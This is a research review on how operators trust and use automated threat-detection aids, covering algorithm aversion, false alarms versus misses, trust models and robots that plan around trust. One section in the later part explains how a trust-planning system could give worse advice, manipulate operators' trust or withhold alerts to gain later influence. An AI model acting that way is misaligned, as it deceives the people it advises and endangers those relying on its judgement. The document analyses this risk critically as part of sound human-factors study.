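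The students were reluctant to hand over the job despite their high expectations. When they chose whose answers would decide their reward, 81% of those who knew the program had done far better still chose their own. Some gave reasons unrelated to accuracy. Among students with a human aid, 44% wrote that they felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves, compared with 17% of those with the program. Perhaps using another student's answers felt more like copying than using a program's did.

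Expecting so much of a machine may also make its errors stand out. If the program and the person each made 30 errors in 200 slides, the program would have made twice as many as the students expected and the person only two thirds as many, so the students would be disappointed by the program and pleasantly surprised by the person. Psychologists call the expectation of near-perfect machines a "perfect automation schema". Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, measured it with a questionnaire that also covers all-or-none thinking about automation. They cite earlier evidence that people tolerate human errors more readily than errors by conventional automation. They think people who expect perfection are likely to lose trust quickly in security robots, which often have to make judgments from incomplete information.

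### The same advice under different labels

People's general expectations of an aid may not predict what they do with a particular recommendation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the public sample included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

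Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice trials, they completed ten scenarios with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most scenarios, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The instructions said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The table shows how often people changed their answers.

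| Description of the source | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Neither group switched significantly more often for the AI than for the human, but the cadets switched almost twice as often when the source was described as well tested. The comparisons are more trustworthy than the percentages, because the paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups (23% and 14%).

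People may still slightly prefer AI advice. The young, educated members of the public came from a survey of 9,000 adults, and the differences between the labels were statistically significant in the full sample. But an effect that takes thousands of people to detect would rarely change an individual operator's decision.

The cadets gave more weight to advice described as well tested, which is reasonable when there is no other evidence about the source. Doing so could not have improved their accuracy here, because the advice was no better when the description was more impressive. A real operator would face the same problem if a supplier exaggerated how thoroughly it had tested a detector.

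The cadets were also better at resisting wrong AI advice. In the easier scenarios, where participants could check the answer themselves, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public switched to the AI's answer in 18% of cases where it was wrong, and the cadets in 8%. The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may be responsible. The cadets may also have switched less because they were better at identifying aircraft. They were right in 77% of the practice trials, while the public were right in only 52%, which is hardly better than guessing and gave them good reason to take advice. The difference in switching remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, but five trials are a crude measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

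Response times can reveal a reaction to the advice's labelled source that doesn't show in people's answers. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 46 online participants who were not recruited as clinicians. Participants looked at X-rays of limbs with a recommendation of "fractured" or "not fractured" above them, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The recommendations supposedly came from an AI in one block of trials and from people in the other. The supposed human advisers were other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. The advice was right about 65% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second, and messages at unpredictable moments urged participants to answer faster.

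In the first experiment, the label made no clear difference to how often people agreed with the advice. In the second, it made a difference only when an X-ray showed no fracture and the advice was right. People then agreed with the radiologists 92% of the time and with the AI 88%. In both experiments, they answered more slowly when the advice came from the AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first and 47 in the second.

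van Maanen and colleagues explained the delay with an evidence accumulation model, in which "agree" and "disagree" race towards a threshold. The evidence grew at the same rate under both labels, but the threshold was usually further away for AI advice. In the first experiment, when the advice was right, "agree" had to cover a distance of 3.51 for human advice and 3.90 for AI advice, at a rate of about 4.01 per second. The additional 0.39 takes 0.39 / 4.01 = 0.10 seconds, which is close to the measured delay.

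According to the model, people gave the evidence full weight whether the advice was labelled as human or AI, but they waited for slightly more evidence before accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but it is very mild. A general tendency to agree with advice, whoever gave it, was 5 to 30 times as large. The higher threshold for AI advice was also less well supported in the second experiment, where one of the four comparisons went slightly the other way. In the first experiment, a programming error made the human advice a little more accurate than the AI's (67% against 64%), which may have added to the difference. A delay of a tenth of a second would hardly matter to an operator with five seconds to decide.

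### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers have long disagreed about whether people prefer advice from a person or an algorithm. "Algorithm aversion" is a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, even when there is evidence that it is better than the alternatives. "Algorithm appreciation" is a preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's. Van Maanen and colleagues cite studies that found each of these, and some that found no difference.

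The evidence for aversion to algorithms is most consistent in medicine. In one study, participants preferred a human radiologist to an algorithm for interpreting MRI scans, even though they had been told the algorithm was more accurate. Expected accuracy cannot explain that choice unless they doubted what they had been told. Aversion seems especially strong when the consequences are serious or the decision involves moral judgment, as decisions about armed threats usually do. Kahn and colleagues give a military example from 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

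However, Dzindolet and colleagues' students clearly expected more of a program than of a person, as did the public in the aircraft study. Among the public, the share who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, whereas among the cadets it was 7 points smaller. Van Maanen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bogert and colleagues, in which people relied more on algorithms than on other people's opinions as a task became harder. This result might also apply to detecting threats in poor video, which is a hard task.

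Researchers disagree partly because their studies compare the algorithm with different alternatives. People can reject its advice because they prefer their own judgement or because they would rather have another person's advice, and only the second preference is evidence that the source of the advice matters. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study expected the program to do better than another student, but still preferred to be paid for their own answers rather than the program's. They would count as appreciating algorithms if researchers measured their predictions, but as averse to algorithms if researchers measured their choices.

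Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of the easier AI trials in both groups, meaning that the advice was right and the participant did not switch. This figure overstates how often people rejected good advice because, judging by the trial counts, it seems to include trials where the participant's first answer was already right. It also doesn't compare AI advice with human advice, which people in the same study followed about as rarely. People may therefore underuse accurate aids, as described in earlier sections, more because they are generally reluctant to give up their own answers than because they dislike machines.

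Studies also differ in the decisions they examine. Someone who chooses a radiologist over an algorithm is deciding who should do a whole job, perhaps with fairness or accountability in mind. An operator who sees a red box around a man at a door only has to decide whether he is a threat. She may dislike automated security and still treat the box as useful evidence.

For quick visual judgements, the source's label seems to matter little beyond the accuracy people expect from it. The evidence is indirect, because neither the aircraft study nor the X-ray study compared each participant's answers with how often they expected each source to be right. People might have expected more of the AI but also disliked taking its advice, and the two effects might have cancelled out. That is less plausible in the aircraft study, where the public and the cadets had quite different opinions of AI's accuracy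 but both groups treated the two sources almost alike.

### Tools and teammates

A robot can seem more like a colleague than a red box does, particularly if it patrols by itself and asks questions. Lin and colleagues distinguish two mental models, or ways of understanding how a robot works. People who see the robot as an advanced tool will mostly care whether its sensors and calculations are reliable, while those who see it as a teammate will also care whether it can judge people's intentions and support its human partner.

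They tested these ideas with 118 students in a simulated town. Each student played a soldier who travelled along a convoy's route with a robot and stopped at 24 places to look for threats. After about 20 seconds at each stop, the robot reported that the scene was safe or threatening and gave a reason. Half the students received physical reasons, such as an X-ray image of something shaped like a weapon, and the other half received psychological ones, such as agitated speech or a hostile posture. The researchers expected physical reasons to make the robot seem like a tool and psychological ones to make it seem like a teammate. Students then rated their confidence in the robot's report and their willingness to act on its recommendations.

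The type of reason made no significant difference to average trust, but the manipulation was weak. When students rated how psychological the robot's judgements were on a five-point scale, they gave the psychological robot an average of 3.2 and the physical one 2.8. Many students may therefore have viewed the two robots in much the same way.

Whether the robot's report matched the scene had a much larger effect on trust. Trust averaged about 4 out of 5 when the robot called a calm street safe or reported a threat on a run-down street with angry people, and about 2.5 when its report contradicted the surroundings. Lin and colleagues consider this rational, because the surroundings help people estimate how likely a threat is. However, people may be most sceptical when a robot's sensors could help them most, such as when it detects a hidden weapon on a quiet street. The average of 2.5 is uncertain,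 because the robot reported a threat in only one calm scene and called only one dangerous scene safe.

The students' existing attitudes were more closely related to their trust when the robot gave psychological reasons. Students who had said beforehand that they were confident in robots' psychological judgements trusted this robot more (a correlation of 0.42), but there was no such relationship for the robot that gave physical reasons (−0.10). So a description that leaves average trust unchanged could still make some operators more trusting and others less. The students only gave ratings and never learned whether the robot was right, so the study can't show which of them trusted it too much or whether their decisions would have differed.

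Making a robot more human-like had little effect on decisions in the simulated drone strikes described earlier, but it may affect people in other ways. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people felt less responsible for a shared task when they worked with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one. It also describes a study in which Chinese participants were more likely to accept a robot's suggestions when it made them indirectly, while German participants were less likely to, so no single conversational style is likely to suit all operators.

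Their own study, for the US Army, compared two styles of conversation in a simulated search with 32 participants. The robot searched a building while the participant watched the road outside and reported people and vehicles. When someone entered the area, the robot asked the participant to confirm or correct its assessment of that person, so the human was advising the robot. The exchange ended there for the 15 participants given the "directive" style, while for the 17 given the "non-directive" style, the robot then replied that it agreed or disagreed.

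Each participant worked at two paces. A new person or vehicle appeared about every ten seconds at the slower pace and about every five seconds at the faster one. The table shows how well participants identified armed people.

| | Directive robot | Non-directive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Identified, slower pace | 92.8% | 88.2% |
| Identified, faster pace | 86.1% | 77.0% |
| Seconds taken, slower pace | 4.2 | 4.0 |
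| Seconds taken, faster pace | 4.0 | 6.0 |

At the faster pace, the two-second difference was statistically significant, but the nine-point difference in identifications was not. Wright and colleagues made many such comparisons with few participants, so even the difference in time needs confirmation. Participants' trust ratings did not depend on the robot's style.

People with the non-directive robot had to watch for an extra message after every exchange, and it sometimes contradicted them. This, rather than the robot's manner, may have caused the delay. Wright and colleagues remark that their experiment could be considered a study of who has the last word. Sending the same number of messages in both styles would have separated the effect of politeness from the effect of reading time. The result is a reason to avoid unnecessary conversation when an operator is busy, whatever the robot's tone.

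### When the source should matter

An ideal operator would be more confident when a program agrees with her than when an equally accurate colleague does, because two people tend to share more mistakes than a person and a program do. Suppose the warehouse operator and her adviser are each right 84.1% of the time, neither favors either answer, and half the scenes contain threats. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right 96.6% of the time. This falls to 93.2% with a correlation of 0.4, which Steyvers and colleagues estimated for a person and a program, and to 90.1% with 0.7, their estimate for two people. If the program's mistakes were more like a person's, with a correlation of 0.6, its advantage over the colleague would shrink by about two thirds. A colleague's agreement may add even less if the colleague has already seen the program's red box, because the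 box could have misled both people.

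## How do false alerts, misses and experience change trust in the aid?

Labels and descriptions shape what operators first expect of an aid, but operators then learn from when it alerts and when it doesn't. When threats are rare, most of a good aid's alerts are false, so it can seem useless to them.

### Why a good aid raises mostly false alerts

Suppose the warehouse aid marks 93% of threats and 7% of harmless scenes, and one scene in a hundred contains a threat. The expected results for 10,000 scenes are as follows.

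| | Aid raises an alert | Aid stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Harmless scene | 693 | 9,207 | 9,900 |
| Total | 786 | 9,214 | 10,000 |

The aid is right in 93% of all scenes, but only 93 of its 786 alerts (12%) are right. Ten alerts in a row will all be false about 28% of the time. Threats are even rarer for some operators. According to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, people who search sonar data for threats on the seabed may go through entire datasets without finding one, and then every alert is false.

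When the aid gives no alert, there is no threat 99.9% of the time. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because there is no threat 99% of the time overall.

Designers can make alerts more believable by raising the aid's threshold, but the aid then misses more threats. For half of this aid's alerts to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%. At that threshold it would catch only 69% of threats. Designers therefore have to choose between more false alarms and more misses, and operators may react differently to each.

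### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

In theory, compliance (acting on alerts) should depend only on how often alerts are correct, and reliance (treating unmarked scenes as safe) only on how often unmarked scenes are safe. An operator who keeps finding that the aid has put red boxes around umbrellas should respond less readily to the boxes. If she finds a burglar in an unmarked scene, she should start checking unmarked scenes herself, which leaves her less time for other work.

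Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 students who did two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a hard-to-read gauge, and they pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One imperfect aid's errors were all false alarms and the other's were all misses, and the researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

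| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were right | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Silences that were right | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Participants agreed with right alerts | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Participants agreed with wrong alerts | – | 35% | – |
| Participants agreed with right silences | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Participants agreed with wrong silences | – | – | 5% |
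| Seconds to respond to a right alert | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

As predicted, participants whose aid missed some failures watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the failures the aid missed, but they still responded to the aid's alerts at once. False alarms slowed responses to alerts, also as predicted, but they seemed to reduce reliance too. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But their joystick errors before any alert were about twice as large as those of the group with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway. Their sensitivity was also well below that of people with no aid (3.03).

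Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the aid as a whole. However, the aid that gave false alarms raised an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid. Participants may therefore have looked at the gauge early because they expected to have to check an alert within seconds. The researchers considered a similar explanation but noted that looking early should have made responses faster, when in fact responses were slower.

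A later experiment, *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler), avoided this problem by showing a cue on every aided trial. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers and answered "threat" or "no threat". Each grid followed a red or green cue and stayed visible for two seconds, and half the grids contained a 3. The researchers measured compliance by how far a red cue lowered a participant's criterion from its unaided level, and reliance by how far a green cue raised it. After every trial, they told participants whether their answer was right.

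In two of the groups, red cues were right 90% of the time, while green cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. This difference in green-cue accuracy had no significant effect on compliance. In the other two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time and the accuracy of red cues varied. Participants relied on the green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but not at all when red cues were right 75% of the time. The green cues were still more accurate than people working alone, who were right only about 75% of the time.

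Each group had only 15 people, so a small effect on compliance could have gone unnoticed. But both experiments suggest that false alarms reduce compliance and reliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. Wiczorek and colleagues doubt that false alarms have the broader effect simply because they are easier to notice, since their participants saw a cue and got feedback either way. They suggest that people fear causing a miss, and so stop relying on an aid when it raises no alarm as soon as they have any reason to doubt it. Reliance also changed more easily than compliance in *Knowing When to Pass*, in which people bet on basketball games with advice from an AI. Those with a more reliable AI were more willing to follow its advice not to bet, but no more willing to follow its advice to bet.

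Half the trials contained a target, so even the worst of these aids raised alerts that were right more than half the time, far more often than the alerts in the warehouse example. An aid that is 60% accurate in a laboratory can therefore be right in a larger share of its alerts than one that is 93% accurate in a quiet warehouse.

### Gunners who reacted in opposite ways

Some operators seem to cope better with false alarms and others with misses. In a US Army Research Laboratory report, *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) put 24 students in the role of a tank gunner. While the simulated tank drove along a route for 15 minutes, the students looked for enemy soldiers, supervised or steered a separate ground robot, and answered spoken questions. They were under pressure because they had too much to do, not because each target had a deadline.

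An aid signalled the direction of each suspected enemy with an icon on the screen and a vibration on a belt. For half the students, it signalled all ten enemies but also gave eight false alerts. For the others, it gave no false alerts but signalled only two of the ten enemies. Both versions were right 60% of the time.

On average, students found 66% of the enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid and 55% with the miss-prone one, but the results depended on how well students had said they could focus and switch their attention. Those who rated themselves low found more enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid, and those who rated themselves high found more with the miss-prone one. Chen and Terrence think the students with low ratings depended on the aid because they found it hard to do several tasks at once. They therefore did well when it marked every enemy and badly when it missed most of them.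 The students with high ratings trusted their own ability to multitask, so they ignored many of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts, including correct ones, and searched for themselves when the aid missed enemies.

The same pattern appeared in the robot task. The result needs repeating because only 12 students used each aid, and they were split again by attention rating. The report also calls a similar interaction for spotting civilians significant, but its statistics correspond to a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the pattern is real, no single threshold would suit every operator.

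### Mines, false alarms and a human teammate

False alarms have had less effect on trust when people could not tell which alerts were false. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people, mostly students, look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. The aid was right 83% of the time throughout. In one block, it raised false alarms in 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines. In another, the rates were 24% and 10%. Participants got no feedback during these blocks, but the researchers told half of them about the false alarm rate before each block.

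Trust ratings did not differ between the block with more false alarms and the block with fewer. People who had just been told the aid's false alarm rate trusted it more in both blocks than people who had not. Those who had not been told reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms, rather than ignoring it. This need not mean that they trusted it more. The aid marked 57 of every 100 images in that block and 45 in the other, so anyone who followed it equally often in both would have reported more mines when it marked more. Neither version of the aid made people more accurate than they were in their second block without it.

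In 2023, researchers at the same university, Dalhousie in Canada, reported a similar experiment that added a human adviser. Fifty students gave a first answer for each sonar image, saw advice from an automated aid and a "co-commander", and answered again. The co-commander was a member of the research team who gave advice that the computer had generated in advance. This advice was right 73% of the time, with equal numbers of false alarms and misses. The aid was right about 70% of the time. For one group, it made false alarms in 25% of trials and misses in 5.6%; for the other group, the rates were reversed.

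Trust in the aid fell over the 340 trials in both groups, and the type of error made no significant difference. But the group whose aid made few false alarms and many misses trusted the co-commander more, and only that group became more confident in their own ability. The researchers suggest that these participants saw mines the aid had not marked and credited themselves and the co-commander. The result for the co-commander only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and it was one of several comparisons. The researchers had told participants that the aid compared objects with a database of known mines, which may have made its false alarms seem excusable.

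According to the theory tested in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, an unreliable aid also lowers trust in the aids near it, because operators treat several automated aids as one. The co-commander seems instead to have gained trust when the aid failed, perhaps because people don't group a human colleague with machines.

In the gauge and digit experiments, people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and false alarms did more damage than misses. The difference in feedback may explain why the sonar results do not match. The warehouse operator learns that an alert was false as soon as the guard finds only a man with an umbrella, but she learns of a miss only when someone notices that something is gone.

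### Trust as a running score

A mathematical model can describe how each encounter changes trust. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, short for "trust inference and propagation", treat a person's trust as a number between 0 and 1. They assume that ratings of trust follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over that range with two parameters. One parameter, α, is the total of the person's good experiences with the robot, and the other, β, is the total of the bad ones. (This β is unrelated to the one in signal detection theory.) The expected level of trust is

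trust = α / (α + β).

After working with the robot, the person adds to both totals:

α increases by s × (share of the robot's judgements that were right)

β increases by f × (share that were wrong)

The weights s and f differ from person to person and determine how strongly successes and failures count. A teammate's report changes the totals too. If the teammate trusts the robot more than the person does,

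α increases by ŝ × (trust in the teammate) × (teammate's trust in the robot − own trust in the robot).

If the teammate trusts the robot less, β increases in the same way by the size of the difference, with its own weight f̂.

Suppose the warehouse operator starts with α = 6 and β = 4, so her trust in a drone is 0.60. For her, s = 2, f = 4, and ŝ = f̂ = 5. The table shows how her trust changes over two sessions with the drone and a report from a colleague whom she trusts at 0.8.

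| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Drone is right 9 times in 10 | 6 + 2 × 0.9 = 7.8 | 4 + 4 × 0.1 = 4.4 | 0.64 |
| Drone is right 6 times in 10 | 7.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 9.0 | 4.4 + 4 × 0.4 = 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Colleague reports trust of 0.9 | 9 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 10.2 | 6.0 | 0.63 |

If the colleague had reported 0.3 instead, β would have risen to 7.2 and her trust would have fallen to 0.56.

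In this model, trust settles after long direct experience at a level that depends on the robot's accuracy and on how heavily the operator weights successes and failures. This operator counts failures twice as heavily as successes, so her trust in a drone that is right 90% of the time would approach 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.4) = 0.82. For one that is right 60% of the time, it would approach 0.43. Because α and β keep growing, each new session changes her trust less. If she had reached α = 90 and β = 20, a session in which the drone got everything wrong would lower her trust only from 0.82 to 0.79, so she would be slow to notice that a software update had ruined the drone's accuracy.

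Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people, each pair working with two simulated drones for 15 sessions. In each session, each person used one randomly assigned drone to check ten locations. At each location, four views appeared, the drone highlighted any view where it detected a combatant, and the person had three seconds to click "Danger" or "Clear". One drone was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. After the session, people saw how many correct choices they and their drone had made. They rated their trust in that drone and passed the rating to their teammate, then rated their trust in the drone the teammate had used.

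The model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, on the scale from 0 to 1. Without the rule for teammates' reports, the errors rose to 0.085 and 0.107. This increase is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because the researchers measured the errors on the same ratings they used to fit the model, and the full version had two more adjustable weights. The simpler version also assumes that trust in a drone stays the same while the teammate is using it, so any change in those sessions adds to its error. A fairer test would fit the weights on the early sessions and predict the later ones.

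The model also treats a false alarm and a miss as the same kind of failure, so it cannot reproduce the differences between them found with the gauge and the digits. It predicts trust ratings, but the experiment did not test whether those ratings predicted when people would follow the drones.

### Robots that plan around trust

A robot that can estimate how much someone trusts it can take that trust into account when giving advice. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested such a system with 54 students. Each student played a soldier in three missions, searching 40 sites for gunmen in each. A drone reported the chance of a threat at each site, and the system recommended going in with or without an armored robot. The robot protected the soldier but took about 15 seconds to deploy. Soldiers who met a gunman without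 it lost health points.

The system updated its estimate of trust after each site with a Beta model similar to TIP. It assumed that people follow a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise choose for themselves. If t is their trust and q is the probability that they would choose the recommended action unprompted, then

probability of the recommended action = t + (1 − t)q.

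The researchers compared three versions. One assumed that everyone gave saving time and protecting health the same priority as it did. Another learned each person's priorities but used them only to predict trust and behaviour. The adaptive version also adopted the person's priorities as its own. In the first experiment, with 30 students, all three versions started with priorities estimated from earlier participants. In the second, with 24, they started without those estimates.

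| | Fixed priorities | Learns but keeps own | Adopts the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: average trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Experiment 1: recommendations followed, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Experiment 1: team performance score | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Experiment 2: average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Experiment 2: recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Experiment 2: team performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

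Adapting to each person raised trust only when the system started with a poor estimate of what people wanted. Neither experiment found a significant difference in team performance. All three versions of the system planned around trust, so the experiments can't show whether planning around trust is better than ignoring it.

A system that plans around trust might give worse advice in order to be trusted. Bhat, Shi and colleagues describe an earlier framework that, when trust is low, deliberately chooses a worse plan that people will find trustworthy, then switches to the best plan once trust is high enough. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) discuss a different problem, from a simulation in which people who distrusted the robot did the opposite of what it advised. The robot could manipulate their trust unless the designers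 explicitly rewarded it for gaining trust. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues say their model removes this problem if the robot and the person have the same priorities. In their model, people who reject advice decide for themselves, so the robot gains nothing by advising the opposite of the action it rates best.

A system could still gain trust by giving worse advice. In the model, trust rises when the recommended action turns out better in hindsight and falls otherwise. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a gunman, and the penalty is 10 points for an injury and 1 point for the delay of using the armored robot. Going in unprotected loses 2 points on average, compared with 1 for using the robot, so the system should recommend the robot. But four times in five there is no gunman, so the delay was unnecessary and trust falls. Advising the soldier to go in unprotected would usually raise trust. If trust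 is 0.5, that advice makes an unprotected entry 50 percentage points more likely than advising the robot would, which loses an average of half a point. A system that looks far enough ahead could accept this loss to gain influence at later sites.

If the system's goals match the soldier's priorities, it will adjust a recommendation to protect his trust only when it predicts that he will benefit overall. Even then, he doesn't get its best judgement about the site in front of him. In a job where 88% of alerts are false, rewarding a system for being trusted would strongly encourage it to withhold alerts.

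### What people say and what they do

Stated trust only weakly predicts how much a particular operator will depend on an aid. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation between them across people was "quite low". In the gunnery experiment, students with high and low attention ratings used the aid in opposite ways but rated their trust in it about the same. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found that less accurate alerts made people rely less on the aid when it gave no alert, as measured by their criterion and response times, but the effect did not appear in people's own estimates.

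Trust may still be part of the reason operators stop responding to false alarms, as *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues. In the second armored-robot experiment, people trusted the adaptive system more than the fixed one and agreed with it more often. But the adaptive system recommended what people already wanted, so they would have agreed with it more often however much they trusted it. By a rough calculation from the model's formula, they would have chosen the recommended action on their own 69% of the time with the adaptive system and 49% with the fixed one.

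Part of the gap between trust and behaviour comes from self-confidence. Chen and Terrence cite earlier research in which operators tended to use automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and to work manually when they did not. An operator who rates her trust in the aid at 5 out of 7 and her self-confidence at 6 may therefore overrule the aid more often than a colleague who rates his trust at 4 and his self-confidence at 3, even though she trusts the aid more.

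## Do the laboratory results hold for moving video, several robots and trained operators?

In the laboratory, people with a good aid usually do better than they would alone but worse than the aid by itself. The same happened in a task where the evidence built up over time. Comparing the two is harder when one person supervises several robots, because the person and the robots then do partly different jobs. Trained X-ray screeners gained almost nothing from an aid that helped novices. No study has used threat video to test the effects of a deadline, or of human rather than automated advice.

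### The nearest experiments

No known experiment combines threat video, a deadline and a comparison between human and automated recommendations. The two-drone task used by Guo and colleagues, which has a three-second limit, comes closest. But the human teammates in that task told participants only how much they trusted a drone, not what they saw in the scene.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes an armored-robot mission like the one in the last section, with a visible clock. Participants weighed a threat level reported by a drone and did not have to judge a scene themselves.

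*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* uses data from a task in which people searched overhead images for a target. Before each search, they chose a cue from either an automated assistant or a human commander. The commander's cue was always right but came five seconds late. Because people were trading accuracy against time, their choices can't show whether they would treat identical advice differently if it came from a person.

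### What moving video adds

A photograph gives an operator all its evidence at once, while a video gives more as it runs. If the errors in each look at a scene were independent, four looks would double her d′. Successive frames are far from independent, because the man's coat hides the same thing in each of them. If the correlation between any two looks is ρ, then

d′ after n looks = d′ of one look × √(n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

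With a ρ of 0.5, four looks raise a d′ of 1 to only 1.26, and no number of looks raises it above 1.41. Watching longer helps most when the scene changes, for example when the man turns and his coat falls open. The coat may stay open for half a second, and an operator who is looking elsewhere will miss it.

Most footage also contains nothing of interest. Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, interviewed five US police officers about their work with video. One detective described searching three or four hours of footage for 15 seconds that mattered, or about one second in every 700 to 1,000. Officers often play recordings at 8 or 16 times normal speed. In many laboratory tasks, by contrast, half the images contain a target.

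The same detective could open four videos at once but could not fully make sense of each. With several feeds, an alert affects where the operator looks as well as what she decides. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, warn that a frame around one suspicious item could lead a screener to miss others that are unmarked. A red box on one feed could likewise lead an operator to miss threats on the other three. The formulas for combining two judgements assume that the operator has the same evidence whatever the aid recommends. That assumption fails if an alert changes what she looks at.

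### A hostile ship among six

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested an aid in a task where evidence built up gradually. Each of 126 online participants steered a ship around a screen and watched how six other ships moved. One of the six was hostile, and either closed in on the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its moves. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so a single move was weak evidence. Participants had no deadline and made between 5 and 35 moves before naming the hostile ship and its behaviour.

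From the sixth move, the aid highlighted the ship whose movements looked most hostile, and it updated the highlight after every move. The aid was right 87% of the time. Participants did eight trials without it, then 16 with it, and then two more without it.

With the aid, participants were right in 75% of trials and needed about 16 moves instead of 20. In earlier versions of the task, unaided people were right about half the time. Participants still scored lower than the aid, partly because the aid only had to find the ship, while they also had to name its behaviour. When they chose the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, which suggests that they chose the right ship in about 81% of aided trials.

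Participants agreed with the aid in 87% of all trials and in 71% of the trials where it was wrong, which implies that they rejected about 11% of its correct recommendations. Because most of its recommendations were correct, at least seven in ten of their disagreements with it were mistakes. So they followed most of the aid's wrong advice and also lost accuracy by overruling it, much as people do with still images.

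Participants' own moves affected the aid's accuracy, so the 71% does not prove that they accepted its advice blindly. If a participant happened to move in step with a harmless patrolling ship, that ship would look like a shadower to both the participant and the aid. Participants also decided when to stop. Those using the aid stopped after about 16 moves, but in simulations its accuracy rose until about the 24th, where it levelled off at 94%. An operator who steers a robot's camera could similarly mislead both themselves and the aid by choosing a poor angle or moving on too soon.

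Half the participants also saw the aid's reason, such as how many of the last 15 moves a ship had spent shadowing them. They paused for longer when the first reason appeared (2.3 seconds, up from 1.7 on the move before), so they probably read it. They also trusted the aid more (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those who saw no reason). But the reasons did not significantly change accuracy, the number of moves or how often people followed wrong advice (74% with reasons and 68% without). Patton and colleagues suggest that people could recognize the behaviour themselves once the aid had pointed out a ship, or that they were too busy remembering past moves to use the reasons.

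In the last two trials, which participants did without the aid, accuracy fell below its level in the first eight. Practice therefore can't explain the improvement with the aid, and using it had not taught participants to do the task better alone.

### How well do video models detect events?

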